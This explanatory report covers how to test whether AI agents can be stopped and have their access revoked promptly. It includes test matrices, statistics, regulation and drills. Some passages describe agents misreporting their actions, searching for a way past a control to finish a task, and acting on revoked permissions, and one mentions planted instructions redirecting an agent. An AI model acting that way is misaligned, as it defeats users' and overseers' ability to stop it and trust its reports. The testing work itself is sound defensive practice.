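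Some protection comes from the companies that make agents. Meta's Muse assistant covers up to $1,000 per claim for problems such as damage, loss and price drops, according to Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts*. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* reports that Bank of America is writing liability rules with agent developers. Visa says purchases through ChatGPT will have spending limits, required approvals and approved merchants, according to Fortune (2026). These measures may prevent some disputes, but they don't settle who pays for an order placed after revocation.

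Payment intermediaries can make an order placed after revocation harder to resolve. For some cards, including Chase's, Stripe has paid the shop with a one-time virtual card and charged the customer's real card just after. If Maria blocked her real card between the two steps, the shop would already have its money and Stripe might have a claim against her. Her bank would see only Stripe's charge, so she would also need to keep the record of the original order.

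### The stop function in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has a rule on stopping AI systems, but it wouldn't help Maria. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to halt the system "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure. For an agent that moves money between accounts, a safe state might mean finishing or reversing a half-completed transfer before it stops.

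The duty covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include AI used in hiring, in assessing people's creditworthiness and in the safety parts of some regulated products. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally qualify, but one that buys coffee machines would not. The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed it. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems classed as high-risk because of their use and 2 August 2028 for those that are part of regulated products.

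Even for a high-risk system, the halt that Article 14 requires wouldn't by itself revoke the system's access to other services. The article also doesn't set a maximum delay for revocation or specify who pays for actions carried out during the delay.

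## How are these controls tested?

The EU AI Act sets no maximum delay for a stop, so a service that wants principals to rely on its controls must set its own limits and show that it meets them. A tester can define a measurement for each of Maria's needs.

| What Maria needs | Measurement | How to get it |
|---|---|---|
| An available stop channel | Share of stop orders the service accepts within 10 seconds | Send orders at random times from outside the service's network |
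| A timely revocation | Revocation delay, at the median and at worst | Keep sending harmless writes with the old credentials |
| | Actions committed after the order | Count them in the service's log |
| | Share of derived credentials that no longer work | Create a known set beforehand, then try each one |
| Reliable notices and confirmations | Time from an action to the notice's arrival | Compare the service's log with delivery receipts |
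| | Share of wrong actions she refuses | Plant errors in her requests |
| All of these without losing useful work | Share of right actions blocked | Repeat the tests with valid authority and correct requests |

Without the last measurement, a service that refused every order would get a perfect score for revocation.

Test writes have to be frequent, because one write every 5 seconds can't measure a 1-second delay. They should also continue after the first refusal, since Google's deleted keys sometimes worked again after failing.

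Testers can often predict a control's delay from its design and compare that with the delay they measure. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026), a preprint, describes a gateway that checks a revocation service for changes every 5 seconds. A revocation at a random moment should wait 2.5 seconds on average and 5 at most, plus network time. The measured delays were 2.6 seconds on average and 5.2 at most. A delay of 9 seconds would have suggested a fault or an overlooked second cache.

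The tester needs to know how many derived credentials exist at the start of the test. Counting only the credentials the server lists will leave out any that are missing from its records. A score of 95% can also be misleading, because 19 read-only tokens may have stopped working while the one token that can make payments still works.

Delays matter more when several agents share a grant. In one of Parakhin's simulations, ten agents each have a 50% chance of acting at every time step, and messages take 10 steps to arrive. If a revocation takes that long to reach all ten, they can carry out about 50 actions before it arrives.

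### A test matrix

Suppose the shop tests revocation with $1 orders that need approval. The shop checks its own database for revocations in the same step that records each order. Maria's login provider sends the shop revocations and also issues the agent's 60-second lease. A separate service records her approvals.

Each column in the table is a moment when Maria revokes. In the last column, the agent's software crashes with an order ready and restarts from its saved state. Maria then revokes, and the shop's server restarts before the order arrives. The cells give the result the shop should see for that order.

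| Condition | Before preparation | Between preparation and commit | During commit | After a restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else is wrong | Refused | Refused | Accepted if the shop recorded the order before the revocation, otherwise refused | Refused, and no earlier order repeats |
| The link from provider to shop is down | Refused once the lease expires | Refused once the lease expires | Accepted, but no further orders once the lease expires | Refused once the original lease expires |
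| The shop has cached an answer that the token is valid | Refused | Refused | Same as the top row | Refused, even if the cache survives the restart |
| The work is in a queue | Refused when the job runs | Refused when the order leaves the queue | Same as the top row, with later jobs refused | Refused, and no job runs twice |
| A second agent places the order | Refused under Maria's grant | Refused under Maria's grant | Same as the top row, with its next order refused | Refused, even with a saved token |
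| The approval service is down | Refused | Refused | Accepted only if the shop had verified the approval and recorded the order before the revocation | Refused, even after the service returns |

The tester should also check Maria's phone. While the link is down, it should show "cannot tell" for the shop, because the shop hasn't received her revocation.

The shop should then run all 24 cells again without a revocation. Most orders should go through, but the shop will still refuse some because the lease has expired or the approval service is down. These refusals show how much useful work failing closed prevents.

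A third run, with the revocation check switched off, shows whether the test can detect a failure. *Stop Means Stop* illustrates why this matters. Three models, reached through a routing service, almost never proposed the risky combination of actions that the paper studied. But in 90 control trials they never combined two harmless lookups either, so the routing service might have caused the result. Through another provider, one of the models, Llama 3.3, proposed the risky combination in about 90% of runs of one task.

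Timing is hardest to control in the "during commit" column. At the agent's usual rate, only 1% of random revocations would land inside a 50-millisecond commit, so a tester would need about 30,000 attempts to get 300 hits. Building a test version of the shop that pauses partway through the commit is much quicker. Zhu and Wang used a similar method in their late-effect suite, where the tester intervened only after the worker program signalled that it had started.

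**Restarts** should be tested on several machines. *Stop Means Stop* describes a LangGraph fault in which a crash at the same point caused an action to repeat on one machine but not on another. The tester should also leave the agent's memory in place. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tests whether memory systems still return records marked as revoked and, separately, whether those records still determine what the agent does. The shop must refuse the order either way, but an agent that keeps acting on an old permission will keep trying to place it.

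### The service's log as the judge

Testers should use the service's own log to determine whether an order was late, because the agent may not know what happened or may misreport it. Task scores are no more reliable than the agent's account, as Santos-Grueiro's τ-bench and coding tests showed.

A co-founder of the security company Mitiga makes a similar argument about real incidents in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* He advises companies to keep the receiving system's log where the agent can't access it and to treat the agent's account of what it did as an unverified claim.

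The log should number revocations and orders in a single sequence. Timestamps from two machines aren't precise enough, because if each clock may be wrong by half a second, nobody can tell which of two events less than a second apart came first. The tester also needs to record when Maria pressed the button, since the revocation delay starts then.

A log can miss an order that bypassed the component that writes the log, so the tester should compare it with an outside record, such as the charges on a test card or the messages in a mailbox the tester owns.

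Services also have to keep logs long enough for someone to find a problem. TechRadar reports that a false tip from one of Anthropic's models to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. A service that deletes its logs after 30 days would have no record left to investigate in a case like that.

### Planted errors

The studies by Anthropic and by Hossain and colleagues tested whether people would refuse unsafe requests, but not in everyday conditions. Such requests are rarer in ordinary use, and people are worse at spotting rare things. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searching images of luggage missed 7% of targets when half the bags contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

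A more realistic experiment would last for weeks. Suppose the shop recruits 400 customers, and each customer's agent sends them ten confirmation requests a day. Over four weeks, each customer answers 280 requests, of which an average of four, or 1 in 70, contain a planted error.

| Detail | Correct request | Planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Payee | Hillside Coffee | Hillside Coffee Outlet |
| Amount | $62 | $82 or $620 |
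| Recipient | Maria's home address | Her previous address |

The customers agree beforehand that some requests will contain deliberate errors, but they don't know when. The shop never carries out an order with a deliberate error, even if the customer approves it. A few minutes later, it asks the customer to approve the correct version.

The shop should randomise:

- **The design of the prompt.** Each customer sees one design throughout, because what she learns from one could affect how she reads another.
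- **The errors.** A random draw decides which requests contain one, which detail is wrong and by how much.
- **Their rarity.** Half the customers get two errors and half get six, which shows whether people catch fewer when errors are rarer.

With two designs, the shop gets about 800 planted errors for each. If customers refuse 60% of the errors with one design and 70% with the other, the 95% interval for the difference is about 7 points either way, assuming a correlation of 0.3 between any one customer's answers. With a study of 40 people, the interval would be about 22 points, which is too wide to distinguish the designs.

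### Reading or reflex?

A customer who refuses 10% of her requests at random will also refuse 10% of the wrong ones, so the refusal rate for errors isn't enough. Let *h* be the share of wrong requests that customers refuse and *f* the share of correct requests they refuse. Suppose that people who read a request always answer correctly, and that the rest answer without regard to its content. The second group refuses wrong and correct requests equally often, so the share of requests that people read is

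*r* = *h* − *f*

In the study by Hossain and colleagues, this gives about 37% for the short description and 62% for the version that summarized the consequence. Some volunteers probably read a request and still misjudged it, so these figures estimate how often the request's content determined the answer. *f* also measures how many right actions the confirmation step blocks.

Response times help identify reflexive approval. A 60-word prompt takes about 15 seconds to read, so someone who approves it in 2 seconds hasn't read it all. But a slow answer doesn't prove that the person read it, because they may have put the phone down.

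The shop can learn more by comparing which kinds of error customers catch. If customers catch wrong amounts but miss wrong addresses, they are probably checking the total and skipping the rest, and the shop should move any change of address to the top. The shop could also ask customers, after a few random approvals, how much they just agreed to pay. It should wait until the last week, since the questions themselves may make people read more carefully.

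The shop should compare the first week with the fourth, because approval fatigue may take days to develop. It should also analyse each customer's first planted error separately, since catching one may make her more alert to later ones. Even so, customers who expect errors are probably more careful than usual, so the experiment is likely to overestimate how many errors customers catch in ordinary use.

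### How many trials are enough?

Suppose a control fails with probability *p* in each independent trial. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after *n* successes:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

| Trials with no late order | Upper limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
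| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |

*Stop Means Stop* gives an upper limit of 1.3% on the failure rate for its 300 runs without a failure, because it uses a two-sided interval. It also notes that 100 trials would miss a 3% failure rate 4.8% of the time. If one late order occurs, the shop needs about 473 trials in total, not 300, to claim a rate below 1%.

At 300 trials per cell, the matrix takes 7,200 trials. If each lasts 10 seconds and they run one at a time, that is 20 hours of automated testing. A limit of 0.1% per cell would take 72,000 trials, or a little over eight days. This may be worthwhile for a large service, since with a million revocations a year, a failure rate of 1% would mean 10,000 late orders, compared with 1,000 at 0.1%.

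The shop shouldn't combine all 7,200 trials into one figure, because successes in the other cells could hide a serious fault in one. Testing many cells also makes it more likely that at least one will pass by luck. If every cell failed 1% of the time, there would still be a 70% chance that at least one of the 24 showed no failures in 300 trials. To be 95% confident that every cell's failure rate is below 1%, the shop needs about 615 trials in each without a failure.

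The trials also have to be independent. If the shop has 20 servers and the test always reaches the same one, you can't learn anything about the other 19 from 300 successes. Repeating one fixed sequence of steps has the same problem, because it will usually give the same result every time.

### Agents that look for a way round

Even 3,000 independent trials show only how often the control fails under the conditions tested. An agent trying to finish its task may search for conditions under which the control fails. Suppose there are 10,000 ways to submit an order and one of them bypasses the control. A test that picks 300 at random has a 97% chance of missing it. An agent that tries them all, one every 5 seconds, will find it within 14 hours.

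Random trials need to be combined with red-teaming, in which people or other agents deliberately try to get past the control. If a red team finds nothing, the control's failure rate is still unknown, because nobody knows how the team's skill compares with the next model's. A shop can limit the damage by suspending an agent after several refused orders, before it can try every way past the control.

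The results also apply only to the service tested, so a perfect score for the shop doesn't show whether the courier's controls work. ERNW found that even within Microsoft, most services it inspected didn't support pushed revocation events. A major software update can make an old result invalid, so the shop should rerun the matrix after each one.

### Ready-made tests

A shared conformance suite would save each service from writing its own tests. The OpenID Foundation has suites for several of its standards, including the financial version of CIBA and the Shared Signals Framework. These test whether products exchange the right messages, but a product could pass and still let a late action through, as happened in the Keycloak experiment by Liu and colleagues.

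Some researchers have published tests of what happens after the message arrives. The tests in *Stop Means Stop* run without a paid model, and a single command recalculates the paper's main figures from the stored data. Other examples are Zhu and Wang's late-effect suite and the automated test that Liu and colleagues made from their definition of a complete revocation. The people who wrote these tests also designed the controls, so the tests may miss the same problems that the controls miss.

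Agreeing on a common test suite will be difficult while the standards are unsettled. Liu and colleagues cite at least five internet drafts on agents' credentials, delegation or revocation. But most of the matrix could work with any of these drafts, because it needs only a way to revoke, a way to attempt an order and access to the service's log.

### The US agencies' guide

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, guidance that covers some of this. It sets out ten voluntary practices for dealing with highly capable AI agents that take significant actions nobody told them to take. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate such agents, though it notes that the practices may also apply to those that deploy them.

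The guide recommends building ways to "rapidly block, contain, or terminate" an agent's activity, but that recommendation doesn't define "rapidly". It also advises organisations to have people and AI systems attack their controls before relying on them, and to expect that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses. It says to use AI attackers only where they couldn't harm critical systems even if they went beyond the test.

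Organisations should also plan shutdowns for when a monitor fails or someone tampers with it, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. This case resembles the matrix row in which the approval service is down.

National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises more specific advice on restarting an agent. The organisation should first verify that its logs, shutdown mechanisms and permission limits work. It should also check that the improved controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did. The shop could apply this advice by adding every late order it discovers to its test matrix.

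The guide is less useful for Maria's situation. It treats actions caused by hostile text as instructed, so if a planted instruction led her agent to buy something, the purchase wouldn't count as a control incident. The Mitiga co-founder also complains that the guide's list of things to monitor leaves out OAuth grants and API tokens, which deployed agents use to act. This omission matters because revocation often means withdrawing those grants and tokens. In April, NSA (2026) announced separate guidance on the risks of agentic AI, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*.

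### Drills

The October guide also recommends drills, which test staff as well as software. In OpenAI's September incident, most of the delay came after staff had received the alert, and testing a token server would not have revealed that delay.

The simplest drill is a discussion. In-Q-Tel (2026), a US investment organisation that works with the intelligence agencies, describes a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI system. Google runs a similar exercise called Wheel of Misfortune, which can re-create past incidents, according to O'Reilly's *Practicing Incident Response Readiness (Preparedness)*. These exercises can show that nobody knows who is allowed to stop an agent, but they don't test whether the stop works.

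For that, a company needs a drill on its live systems, which could go like this:

1. The organiser lists everything the company's real agent can access. In IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent*, an industry specialist recommends reviewing an agent's last 60 days of activity before retiring it. The same review is useful here.
2. She sets up a test agent with similar access, its own credentials and a $1 spending limit. It queues a job and passes some work to a second agent.
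3. At a random time, which may be at night, she reports to the staff on duty that the test agent is misbehaving.
4. She records when they decide to stop it and when each service starts to refuse it.
5. She keeps trying the old credentials for a day and looks for access that everyone forgot. IT Brew gives the example of a Google Cloud setting that continues to trust tokens from Microsoft's Entra.
6. The staff restore the agent's access, and she checks that no old work resumes by itself.

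Waiting for permission may account for much of the delay. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reports that CISA urged organisations in December 2026 to authorise containment in advance. The advice concerns break-ins by AI agents, but it also makes sense for a company's own agent. If night staff have to wake a director for approval before they can revoke the agent's access, the company should include that time in its revocation delay.

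Drills are too rare to establish a failure rate. Four successful drills in a year rule out only failure rates above about 53%. Drills are more useful for finding problems that nobody thought to test automatically, such as a stop code locked in an office that is closed at night.

Maria can test the stop control herself in about ten minutes. She asks her agent to add coffee filters to her basket every minute, then presses stop and watches the basket from a device the agent can't use. If filters keep appearing, she has found out without spending anything that the stop failed, and she can remove the agent's access to her card before she needs to stop an expensive purchase.
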